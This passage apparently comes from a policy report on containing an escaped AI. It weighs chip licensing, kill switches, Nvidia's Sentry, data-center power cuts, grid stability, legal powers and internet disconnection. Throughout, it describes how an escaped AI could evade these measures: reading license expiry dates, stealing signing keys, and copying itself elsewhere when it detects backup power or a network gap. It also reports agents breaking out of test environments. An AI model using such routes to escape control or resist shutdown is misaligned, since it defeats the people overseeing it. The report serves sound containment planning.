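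The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, made a similar proposal the same month in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). That April, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) set out a minimal version of licensing that a firmware update could deliver. It estimated that existing chips with certain fairly common security features could support licensing within a year. But in December, CNAS (2024) was still urging the government to fund research on hardware-enabled mechanisms and to reward companies that developed them.

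Multi-party approval would make a license or stop order valid only if several independent parties had signed it. If a license needed three signatures out of five, a thief with one stolen key couldn't issue one, and no government could cut off its rivals alone. If license renewals and stop orders each needed four of the five, any two parties could stop every chip by refusing to sign renewals, or prevent a shutdown by refusing to sign the stop order. The cryptography is well established, but its use to control AI chips is only a proposal.

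Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose the most ambitious design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study for the British research agency ARIA. A second processor beside the AI chip would check the chip's computations against rules, such as a size limit or a licensing requirement. Officials could respond to an unforeseen emergency by changing the rules without replacing the hardware, but whoever can change the rules would have great power over the chips. A secure enclosure would protect the hardware and, ideally, permanently disable it if someone tampered with it.

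In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider building shutdown controls into new chips, adding them to existing ones, or changing only firmware or software. These are design studies, and a full version would need new hardware.

| Mechanism | What stops the chip | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote disabling | A signed stop order | Proposal; Nvidia says its chips don't have it |
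| Offline licensing | An expired or missing license | Proposal, with a published design for existing chips |
| Multi-party approval | Depends on which message needs the signatures | Proposal |
| Flexible guarantees | A violation of the current rules | Proposal, with design studies |
| Location verification | Nothing | In use on some chips |
| Nvidia's Sentry | Nothing; it stops an agent instead | Launched in September 2026 |

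### How quickly refusing licenses would work

If licenses last 30 days and expire at evenly spread times, an issuer that refuses every renewal will stop a tenth of the chips within three days, half within 15 and all within 30.

Licenses would expire far too slowly to contain an AI that doubles every 12 hours, as assumed earlier. At that rate, 15 days is enough for 30 doublings, or roughly a billion-fold growth, so the AI would run out of chips to take long before most licenses expired. Still, no licensed chip would run past day 30.

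Growth and expiry can go into one formula. If each copy uses one chip, and new copies land at random on chips that still work, then

N = N0 × 2^(t/d) × (1 − t/L)

where N0 is the number of copies when the refusals begin, N is the number after time t, d is the doubling time and L is the length of a license. The last part is the share of chips still running. In this model, the number of copies keeps rising until the time left before the final expiry falls to d/ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. With a 12-hour doubling time, that is about 17 hours. Copies would therefore keep increasing until the last day of a 30-day license, but if licenses lasted 17 hours or less, the number would fall from the start.

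The drawback of short licenses is that any failure of the licensing service also stops legitimate work. The table assumes 10 copies at the start and also shows the effect of a six-hour outage if owners renew only at the last moment.

| License length | Average chip stops after | Last chip stops after | Most copies at any one time | Legitimate chips stopped by a six-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
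| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | As many as the available chips allow | 0.8% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | About 6,200 | 3.6% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 24 hours | About 11 | 25% |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 10 | 50% |

If people noticed the AI while it still had only 10 copies, one-day licenses would hold it to roughly that number and then stop it. But with licenses this short, a fairly ordinary outage would stop a quarter of the world's licensed chips.

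Owners such as hospitals could protect themselves from outages by renewing early. If everyone renewed halfway through a one-day license, an outage of less than 12 hours would not stop any chips. However, each chip would then always have between 12 and 24 hours left, so refusing to renew the licenses would take 18 hours on average to stop a chip instead of 12, which would give the AI more time.

The formula can overestimate how long an AI would keep running. A model that needs several chips stops when the first of their licenses expires, unless it can move to other chips. With eight chips and independent expiry dates, this happens after 3.3 days on average under 30-day licenses. The formula can also underestimate the time, because an AI that could read the expiry dates would choose the chips with the most time left.

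### Which chips to stop

A license identifies a chip, but not the program running on it. If an AI took over part of a company's server, the company might go on renewing the licenses in good faith, and the issuer would see nothing unusual.

The issuer could refuse every renewal, as assumed in the arithmetic above, but that would also stop all legitimate work on licensed chips. Officials would probably hesitate for days before doing it, which would cancel the advantage of short licenses. To refuse only suspect chips, the issuer would need a list of them from victims, cloud companies or investigators.

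An owner who knows that a server is running an escaped AI can unplug it, so licensing would be most useful where the owner doesn't cooperate or can't be found. This could happen with smuggled chips, machines rented under a false name, or a cloud company that ignores warnings. Chips that reported more about what they were running would be easier to target, but their owners would have to reveal more about their business.

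### Chips a license could not reach

The first difficulty is that chips already sold lack the control. A firmware update could bring some of them into a licensing scheme, but the owners would have to install it, and people holding smuggled chips have a strong reason not to. If only new chips had the control, coverage would depend on how fast they replaced old ones. If chips stay in use for five years and sales are steady, a fifth of the chips in use would have the control after one year. If sales instead doubled every year, about half would have it after one year and 90% after three, but the remaining chips could still be enough for an escaped AI.

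The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024. If each copy of an escaped AI needed two chips, 640 copies could run on fewer than 1% of those chips.

An escaped AI could also run on chips from companies outside the scheme. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, quotes the former US official Chris McGuire as saying that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. An AI forced onto Huawei's chips would therefore be slower or need more of them. A small enough model could run on household devices, which these schemes would not cover either.

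The risk of tampering depends on the attacker. A smuggler has the chip in hand and can pay a laboratory to attack it. An escaped AI on a hijacked server has no physical access unless people help it, so it would have to find a flaw in the firmware or steal the private licensing key. Both are plausible, since the July 2026 agents did similar things at OpenAI. Stealing the key would be worse, because the thief could then sign valid licenses for any number of chips.

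Even with these gaps, licensing could slow an escaped AI by leaving it fewer and weaker machines. This could help contain the AI but would be very unlikely to eradicate it.

### Knowing where a chip is

Location verification shows roughly where a chip is but cannot stop it from running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists it separately from offline licensing, and a chip can have either one without the other.

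The usual way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most about 100 km away. Delaying the answer could make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. However, someone who had extracted the chip's secret key could answer for it from another place. The Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles, which is usually enough to tell one country from another.

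Engineers have demonstrated a way to locate chips on Nvidia's H100s, according to Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. Nvidia also built its own version, which TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described as an optional software update that estimates location from communication delays. When Nvidia launched its fleet-monitoring software, it told customers that the software could not disable a chip or change how it runs. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling because customers could decline to install it.

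Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips must now use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 data center chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

In an emergency, a list of chips and their locations would help officials work out whom to call. But location checks wouldn't reveal the emergency, because a hijacked chip that stays in its rack would still pass them.

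### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, proposed the Chip Security Act in 2025 to catch advanced chips on their way to China and other restricted countries. Huizenga offered a version for the House defense bill in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a reliable way to check whether anyone had illegally diverted an exported data center chip.

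Instead of an electronic check, companies could use inspections, inventories, or statements from a trusted company that keeps secure control of the chips. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, which would be the most useful part of the bill in a search for an escaped AI.

The June text leaves out several things:

- **Disabling chips:** It doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, here meaning a function that disables the chip, or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.
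- **New hardware:** It doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location checks.
- **Chips in the United States:** The requirements apply only abroad, so they would not help officials find a copy running in an American data center.

The bill's clause on kill switches states only that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require one, so the Action Fund overstates it in saying the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The clause also preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law. Commerce might therefore still try to require a kill switch under those powers, and a company might then challenge the requirement in court.

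The bill has wide support in Congress. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its cosponsors include Ted Lieu, who also sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), it was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill by November, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

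On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defense bill. Negotiators had made only minimal changes, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but had not yet released the final text. Congress must still pass the bill, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

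### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia published its case against kill switches in August 2025, while under pressure from both the United States and China. Some American policymakers wanted chips that could be disabled remotely. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, China's internet regulator suspected that Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules, already had a backdoor for this purpose, and demanded documents. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor.

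Nvidia mainly argues that a built-in disabling function creates a single point of failure, which hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also argues that customers would lose trust in American technology, and points out that medical scanners and air-traffic radar use its chips.

The main precedent for shutdown controls built into AI chips is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read users' messages. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw in that access system. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says only one commercial phone used the chip.

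The comparison is only partly fair. A license check doesn't need to read anyone's data, and a publicly disclosed scheme would avoid the secrecy that is one of Nvidia's complaints. A scheme limited to data centers would also leave out the chips inside most scanners. But the objection about a single point of failure still applies. Requiring several signatures, using different keys for different groups of chips, and slowing chips instead of stopping them would limit the damage from a mistake or an attack, but would not remove the risk.

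The Center for Cybersecurity Policy made similar arguments about an earlier version of the Chip Security Act, which would have required officials to study how to modify illegally acquired chips. It warned that attackers could exploit the same flaw in chips used by American and allied governments, hospitals and infrastructure, and that old chips could stay vulnerable for years. It also doubted that location data would mean much without context, since a server in Singapore, for example, might belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company.

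Supporters reply that location software can be visible to the owner, can use secure channels that chips already have, and can't affect what a chip computes. The Semiconductor Industry Association still called the bill's features "complex, costly, and unproven" in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The Action Fund calls the industry's demand for proof at global scale a Catch-22, because it rules out the deployment that would provide the proof. Nvidia's own rollout has since greatly weakened the charge that the technology is unproven.

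These replies are persuasive for location checks, but they don't defend disabling chips. The Action Fund says it doesn't want kill switches either. Offline licensing therefore has little support on either side, which may explain why it has advanced so little since 2024.

China's suspicions would be another obstacle. The regulator also questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give Americans access to secure systems. If Beijing objects to a chip that reports its location, it would surely object more to one that needs an American license to keep working. Chinese buyers would have another reason to choose domestic chips, which the scheme would not cover unless a treaty included them.

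### What Nvidia's Sentry does

Nvidia launched Sentry on September 28, 2026, after several AI companies reported agents breaking out of test environments. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* uses the popular name in its headline, but the article more accurately describes Sentry as a safety net rather than a universal off switch.

Sentry is security software that runs on the BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. In Nvidia's design, the BlueField-4 sits on the only path between an agent and its model. Sentry checks the agent's requests against rules set by the organization that runs it, and examines the memory of the environment the agent is working in. If the agent breaks a rule, Sentry can cut it off within milliseconds, according to an October technical post (NVIDIA, 2026). Since Sentry runs on its own hardware,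 an agent that took over the main processor could not simply turn it off. Sentry also keeps tamper-evident records for investigators.

In the launch post, NVIDIA (2026) argues that agents need independent controls because the existing ones had failed. Sentry fits that aim well, and it doesn't contradict Nvidia's earlier position, because the customer controls it and it doesn't disable the AI chip. But Sentry acts within milliseconds only once it has recognized a violation, and recognition was the slow step for OpenAI in July.

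Sentry also needs supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), and an organization has to choose to deploy it. It could make it harder for an AI to escape a developer's servers, but Nvidia couldn't use it against a copy already running on a machine without Sentry.

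## Cutting power to data centers

Every AI chip needs electricity, so cutting the power could stop a copy of an escaped AI even on hardware that has no licensing scheme and no cooperative developer. But data centers have several layers of backup power, so if a utility disconnects one and nobody does anything else, the computers will usually stay on.

### From the grid to the chip

A large AI site draws power from a high-voltage transmission line, and a substation at or near the site lowers the voltage. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches to batteries the instant the grid voltage drops. Distribution units divide the supply among the server racks. Backup generators connect ahead of the UPS, so they can run the computers and recharge the batteries.

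| Point in the chain | Who can switch it off | What happens to the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | Grid operator or utility, usually by remote control | Batteries and then generators take over |
| Substation | Utility or site owner | Batteries and then generators take over |
| Generators or on-site power plant | Site staff, or a supplier that stops delivering fuel | They stop when the batteries run out, if the grid is also off |
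| UPS | Site staff | Everything behind it stops, except racks with their own batteries |
| Distribution unit or single rack | Site staff | Those racks stop |

The batteries typically last 5 to 15 minutes at full load, which is long enough because a diesel generator usually starts within a minute. Many sites store enough fuel for one or two days and have contracts for more, so they can run without the grid for as long as fuel deliveries continue.

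Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group tracks data centers, notes that backup generators can often supply a site's full peak demand, but that this is increasingly not the case at the largest AI sites. Fuel may be one reason. Diesel generators burn roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) site would need about 70,000 gallons an hour, or eight tanker trucks. Cutting the grid feed to a site with partial backup would stop some of its computers within minutes, but the ones running the escaped AI might stay on.

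Other sites are building their own power plants. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 announced projects of over 100 MW. The largest are AI campuses of several gigawatts that would run entirely on their own power, and others would combine grid power with smaller plants on site. Epoch AI expects almost all sites to connect to the grid eventually, even those that start with their own plants. To cut power to a site with a gas plant, the utility would have to open its switches and someone else would have to stop the plant or its gas supply.

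### The July 2024 event in Virginia

An accident in Northern Virginia showed that a data center may keep running with little disruption when it leaves the grid. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, which caused six voltage drops in 82 seconds, the longest lasting 66 milliseconds. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centers, according to the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids.

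The data centers' own equipment had moved them to backup power; no utility had disconnected them. Many had a control that counts voltage disturbances and, after three within a minute, typically keeps the site on backup until staff reconnect it by hand. About 1,260 MW, most of the lost demand, dropped off at the third disturbance and stayed off the grid for hours.

An engineer who designs data center power systems at Amazon describes such a switch in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. The computers keep running without losing a transaction, which is a success for the data center but would be a failure for anyone trying to stop an AI.

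### Switching off inside the building

An emergency power-off is a button or set of switches, usually near an exit, that cuts power to a computer room, including battery power. It exists mainly to protect firefighters and people in danger of electrocution. Some data centers don't have one, because a single accidental press can cause a major outage. To cut the power, their staff would have to open the breakers one group at a time.

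| | Emergency power-off | Disconnection by the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the computers stop | Seconds | Minutes without generators; otherwise hours, days or never |
| People needed | Someone in each room or building | A control-room operator, sometimes a field crew |
| Damage | Loss of unsaved work, possible file corruption, some hardware failures | Little while backup power lasts |
| Restart | Hours to days | Little to restart if backup power held; otherwise hours to days |

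The emergency power-off is better for stopping an AI, but it works on one room or building at a time. Epoch AI estimates that each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, can draw about 147 MW. Shutting down a campus like that would take a prepared team with access to every building.

If the utility disconnects a data center, an escaped AI that could read the site's monitoring systems might notice the switch to batteries and use the remaining minutes or hours of power to copy itself elsewhere. Staff should therefore cut the site's outside network connections first, or at the same time.

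A sudden stop does little lasting harm to AI training, which can resume from the last saved copy of the model. An escaped AI's stored weights survive too, so staff would need to keep the power off until they had isolated or wiped the drives.

Restoring power carelessly can do more damage than cutting it. In May 2017, a worker at a British Airways data center near Heathrow disconnected the power and then restored it in an uncontrolled way, causing a surge that damaged servers. The failure disrupted travel for about 75,000 passengers, and the airline's parent company put the cost at around £80 million.

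If there is time, the best sequence is to stop the software, let the site's power demand fall, and then open the switches. This protects the equipment and the grid, but it depends on controls that an escaped AI might have compromised, so a manual way to cut the power is still worth having.

### What a sudden disconnection does to the grid

A grid has to generate almost exactly as much electricity as its customers use. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the generators briefly produce too much, which raises the voltage and the frequency, which is normally 60 hertz in North America. Equipment that detects an unsafe level disconnects to protect itself. The surplus grows if another data center disconnects, but if a power plant does, the grid can end up with too little power.

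In July 2024, frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. A larger event occurred on July 22, 2026, when another line in Northern Virginia failed and data centers again switched to their generators. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, recorded an initial drop in demand of 2,970 MW, which raised the voltage and caused a second group of data centers to disconnect. In all, about 3,800 MW of load disconnected, and demand across PJM's system fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW.

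PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes; the standards allow 30. But Henry reports in *Large Load Risk* that the frequency spike was visible across the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of the eastern half of the continent. Both events were accidents, whereas operators could prepare for an intentional shutdown.

The effect of cutting power to a data center might still be hard to predict. NERC assessed about 33,000 MW of working data centers and found that grid models could not predict how 77% of that load would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. Disconnecting one site could therefore push its neighbors off the grid too, as the second wave in July 2026 did.

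### Four large sites at once

Suppose utilities in Texas disconnect four AI sites at the same moment, each drawing 1,000 MW. Most of Texas has its own grid, run by ERCOT, with only weak links to neighboring grids. Like other grid operators, ERCOT holds reserves, mostly spare generating capacity in case a power plant fails. Spare capacity doesn't help when demand disappears, so ERCOT would depend on how quickly the running generators can reduce their output.

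ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) gives 3,200 MW as the most demand the Texas grid can lose in one disturbance while keeping its frequency stable. Losing four 1,000 MW sites at once would exceed that limit by 800 MW. Losing three would leave a margin of 200 MW, which a neighboring data center could easily use up by switching to its generators.

A standard formula shows how little time there is to react. Before any generator responds, frequency rises at a rate of

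R = f × P / (2E)

where R is the rise in hertz per second, f is the normal frequency, P is the lost demand and E is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machinery. If E is 200 gigawatt-seconds, a plausible value for Texas, losing 4 gigawatts gives

R = 60 × 4 / (2 × 200) = 0.6 hertz per second

At that rate, frequency would reach 60.3 hertz in half a second. An expert quoted in E&E News' *Texas takes aim at threat of ‘cascading’ outages* gives 60.3 hertz as an example of a level at which equipment trips. Automatic controls would start to slow the rise, but no person could act in time.

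The solution is to disconnect the sites one after another. At ten-minute intervals, the fourth site would lose power half an hour after the first, and no single disconnection would come near the limit. An escaped AI that doubled every 12 hours would grow by only about 3% in that half hour. Disconnecting all the sites at once would make sense only if the AI spread much faster or if the first cut would alert copies at the other sites.

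Abilene is probably the only site in Texas close to that size today, so the example is slightly premature. But ERCOT has identified four groups of large users, mainly data centers, that could each cause a loss of more than 3,200 MW if they used all the power ERCOT has approved for them. For now, each group uses less than that.

NERC warns that reconnecting a large block of demand too quickly can also unbalance the grid, and recommends that operators agree in advance on how fast sites may reconnect.

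### New rules for data centers

Until now, federal reliability standards have not applied directly to data centers. On July 16, 2026, six days before the second Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write standards for them by the end of the year (National Law Review, *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers*, 2026). The proposed rules passed their final industry ballot in October. They would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

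According to Mali (2026) in *Reliability Compliance Update*, one of NERC's three proposed standards covers communication between data centers and grid operators, and how data centers respond to operating instructions. This would be useful in an AI emergency because officials who needed to disconnect a site would have a known contact there. But these instructions are meant to protect the grid, and a site could follow one by switching to its generators instead of shutting down.

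Other new rules are meant to keep data centers connected. In Texas, large computing sites must now stay on the grid through brief disturbances. Sites that don't could be ordered to disconnect, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. PJM has drafted similar requirements for sites of 50 MW or more, and NERC's are likely to follow in 2027. These rules are compatible with a planned shutdown and would make one safer, because neighboring sites would be less likely to disconnect at the same time.

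### What else stops

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told USA Today that stopping an AI in one building could be "trivially easy", since someone could just pull the plug. But cutting the power would also stop everything else in the building.

In October 2022, batteries caught fire at a data center in Pangyo, near Seoul, South Korea, and the operator cut the building's power so that firefighters could safely use water. About 32,000 servers belonging to Kakao, which runs the country's dominant messaging app, went down. Its messaging, payment and taxi services failed. Kakao had copies of much of its data elsewhere, but some of the tools it needed to switch over were in the same building. Full recovery took 127 hours and 30 minutes, and Kakao estimated its short-term cost at about 40 billion won, or $28 million.

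That was the cost to one company of losing one building, and it leaves out what taxi drivers and shops lost. The harm from cutting power to an AI site depends on what else runs there. A campus that only trains one company's models could lose power with little immediate effect on the public. A cloud data center might also hold hospital records, payroll systems and payment services. Hospitals have backup generators, but these don't restore access to patient records stored in a data center that has lost power.

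Large cloud companies spread important services across several buildings, so losing one should do less harm than it did to Kakao. But automatic failover may also move the AI's work to another building.

Where the utility cuts the power also matters. Disconnecting the line that serves only the data center leaves the neighborhood's power on, whereas shutting down a shared substation cuts off homes and clinics while the data center runs on diesel generators.

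Vermeer also doubts that companies would use the power switch in time. An operator that shuts down a building risks lawsuits and angry customers. Vermeer argues that if the operator faces no liability for leaving the power on, using the switch may never be rational. A law could change this by protecting operators who cut power in good faith during an emergency and holding liable those who delay unreasonably.

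### Who could order a disconnection

The owner of a data center can switch it off at any time, subject to its contracts. Governments have several powers over electricity that might apply if an owner refused, but these powers were written for shortages, storms and attacks, and none mentions a dangerous AI.

Texas has the clearest authority to disconnect data centers. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, requires large, noncritical electricity users to accept power cuts when the grid operator has to shed demand, according to Utility Dive. People also use "kill switch" for this kind of remote disconnection from the grid, as in Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The requirement applies only to sites connected after December 31, 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and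 Operation*, so most existing sites are exempt.

According to White & Case, a Texas order requires a data center run by the company Crusoe to disconnect completely from the grid when the grid operator, ERCOT, tells it to in a transmission emergency. ERCOT must give at least 60 minutes' notice when practicable. An hour's warning is sensible in a power shortage but could be a serious problem if the aim is to surprise an AI. The requirement also covers only grid power, so the site's computers could keep running on other sources.

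Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary give temporary orders about generating and delivering electricity in an emergency. The law lists shortages, sudden increases in demand and "other causes", and a government lawyer could try to stretch that last phrase to cover an escaped AI. But the orders it lists are about supplying power to people who need it. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used this section to let grid operators call on backup generators at data centers, a kind of order that takes a site off the grid but leaves its computers on.

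Section 215A of the same law fits better if the AI is attacking the grid. After the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the Energy Secretary can order emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time. A malicious electronic attack on critical electric infrastructure is one of the grounds for declaring an emergency. An AI that only copied itself between data centers probably wouldn't qualify, and a court might have to decide whether software can act maliciously.

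Some other countries have broader laws. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security. The regulations lapse after 30 days. They can allow officials to take or destroy property, which would plausibly cover switching off a data center and its generators, although no government has used the Act this way.

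In the United States, a law specifically authorizing power cuts to data centers would be safer than a creative reading of existing electricity law. It would have to cover generators and batteries as well as the grid connection, and require each order to name the computers that must stop, because otherwise an owner could obey the order and keep computing.

### How much computing a few switches could stop

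The largest AI sites are few enough to list. In late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 of them, with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment and 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. These were the five largest:

| Site | Owner | Capacity for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle, used by Anthropic | Amazon | 1,037 MW |
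| Stargate Abilene, used by OpenAI | Oracle | 824 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW |

Together, the five sites have 28% of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks. Its database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, with wide uncertainty, so these sites may account for roughly an eighth of the total.

Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If those five companies and SpaceX agreed to switch off their AI data centers, training at the largest scale would nearly stop outside China. That would be an enormous step, but only six companies would have to agree to it, rather than thousands.

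Power demand is also becoming more concentrated at single sites. The largest site's power capacity has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Disconnecting that site at full load, including its cooling, could remove almost as much demand as the first wave of the July 2026 event.

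An escaped AI needs far less power than this. In the earlier worked example, 640 copies used two chips each. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, those 1,280 chips would draw about 2.6 MW, around a twentieth of the size at which NERC's proposed rules begin. That load could be spread over hundreds of buildings. Epoch AI says it often misses sites below 100 MW, partly because it finds data centers by looking for large cooling units, generators and substations in satellite images. A few racks in an ordinary office building have none of these, and an electricity meter can't show what the chips are computing.

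Even many of the larger sites are outside the control of the companies that build frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that much of the world's AI computing power belongs to other users. Cutting the power at every site that OpenAI and Anthropic use would still leave plenty of chips elsewhere for an AI that could break into those systems or pay for access.

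A US order to cut power would have no legal force at foreign sites, including those in China. China has about 11% of the world's AI computing power, measured by electricity use, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Its largest sites are much smaller than America's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Its smaller capacity is a disadvantage for training a leading model, but Horinger could still run a very large number of copies of an existing one.

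*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), the main study of last-resort measures, covers what the United States could do alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. It excludes cutting power to data centers as a more local measure, though Vermeer thought such measures were likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. That seems right, since switching off the largest sites could stop an AI that depends on them and would leave a more widely spread one with fewer and slower machines. The surviving copies could still communicate and look for new machines as long as they had a network.

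## Cutting internet connections

Disconnecting the network cuts off any program that gets its instructions from a model elsewhere. The programs that agents left on Hugging Face's machines in July 2026 worked this way, so disconnecting the network would have left them idle. A copy that has its own model and harness can keep running without a connection.

Few disconnections are complete, and the speed of any remaining link limits what an AI can do with it. Copies can coordinate by exchanging text, which takes almost no capacity, but spreading to a new machine may require transferring the model's weights, which takes far more. The table assumes three link speeds and two model sizes, the 119 GB model from Palisade's tests and a one-terabyte model.

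| Speed of the remaining link | 1,000-word message | 119 GB model | 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second (office fiber) | Almost instant | 16 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 20 megabits per second (satellite upload) | Almost instant | 13 hours | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second (badly degraded link) | A twentieth of a second | 11 days | 93 days |

A partial shutdown could therefore greatly slow an AI's spread while barely affecting its coordination. But the spread might not slow at all if a copy of the weights, such as an open-weight model on a local server, was already on the AI's side of the cut.

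### Disconnecting a building or a company

In the USA Today interview, Vermeer also described blocking one building's internet access as an easy case. Staff can turn off the routers that connect the site to the outside or unplug the fiber. But large data centers normally have lines from several companies, which enter at different points so that one accident can't isolate the site. Many also have a separate connection, sometimes over a mobile network, that engineers use when the main one fails. Staff have to cut all of these. After that nobody can manage the site remotely, so the people who will remove the AI need to be inside already.

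Isolating a whole company involves the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the internet's separate networks use to exchange information about where to send traffic. Each network announces the blocks of addresses that others can reach through it, and neighboring networks pass the announcement on. If a network withdraws an announcement and no other network offers a route, the rest of the internet cannot reach those addresses.

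Facebook accidentally disconnected itself from the internet on October 4, 2021. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the capacity of its backbone, the private network between its data centers, took the backbone down. Facebook (2021) explained that its DNS servers automatically withdraw their BGP announcements when they can't reach the data centers, since this usually means the servers have a bad connection. With the backbone down, they all withdrew their announcements, so nobody could look up Facebook's addresses, although the DNS servers were still working. According to Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, it looked from outside as if someone had "pulled the cables" from every data center at once.

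In October 2021, Facebook's services were down for about six hours, while other companies' networks kept running. BTW Media reports that the engineers had lost both their normal and their backup access and had to repair the network on site. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) recounts that employees also lost email and internal messaging, and that some couldn't enter their offices because their badges had stopped working.

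The outage is fairly encouraging for containment. A company with data centers around the world isolated them very quickly, without help from any government or other network operator. Copies of an AI inside one data center could still have communicated with each other, but not with the outside. A company that did this on purpose would first have to send people to the sites and make sure they had doors and phones that work without the network.

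If a company refuses to disconnect, the networks that link it to the rest of the internet can stop carrying its traffic. In November 2008, two network providers cut off McColo, a California hosting company whose customers controlled several large botnets, and spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds. A few days later, McColo briefly got back online through another provider, and the operators of one botnet used the time to move its control servers to Russia. An escaped AI could use a similar gap to copy itself elsewhere.

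### Disconnecting a country

National internet shutdowns are common, and governments usually carry them out through orders to telecom companies. Uganda, for example, ordered its providers to suspend public internet access before the January 2026 election, with reported exemptions for some critical services, according to Pulse Ghana's *15 African countries that have restricted the internet or social media*.

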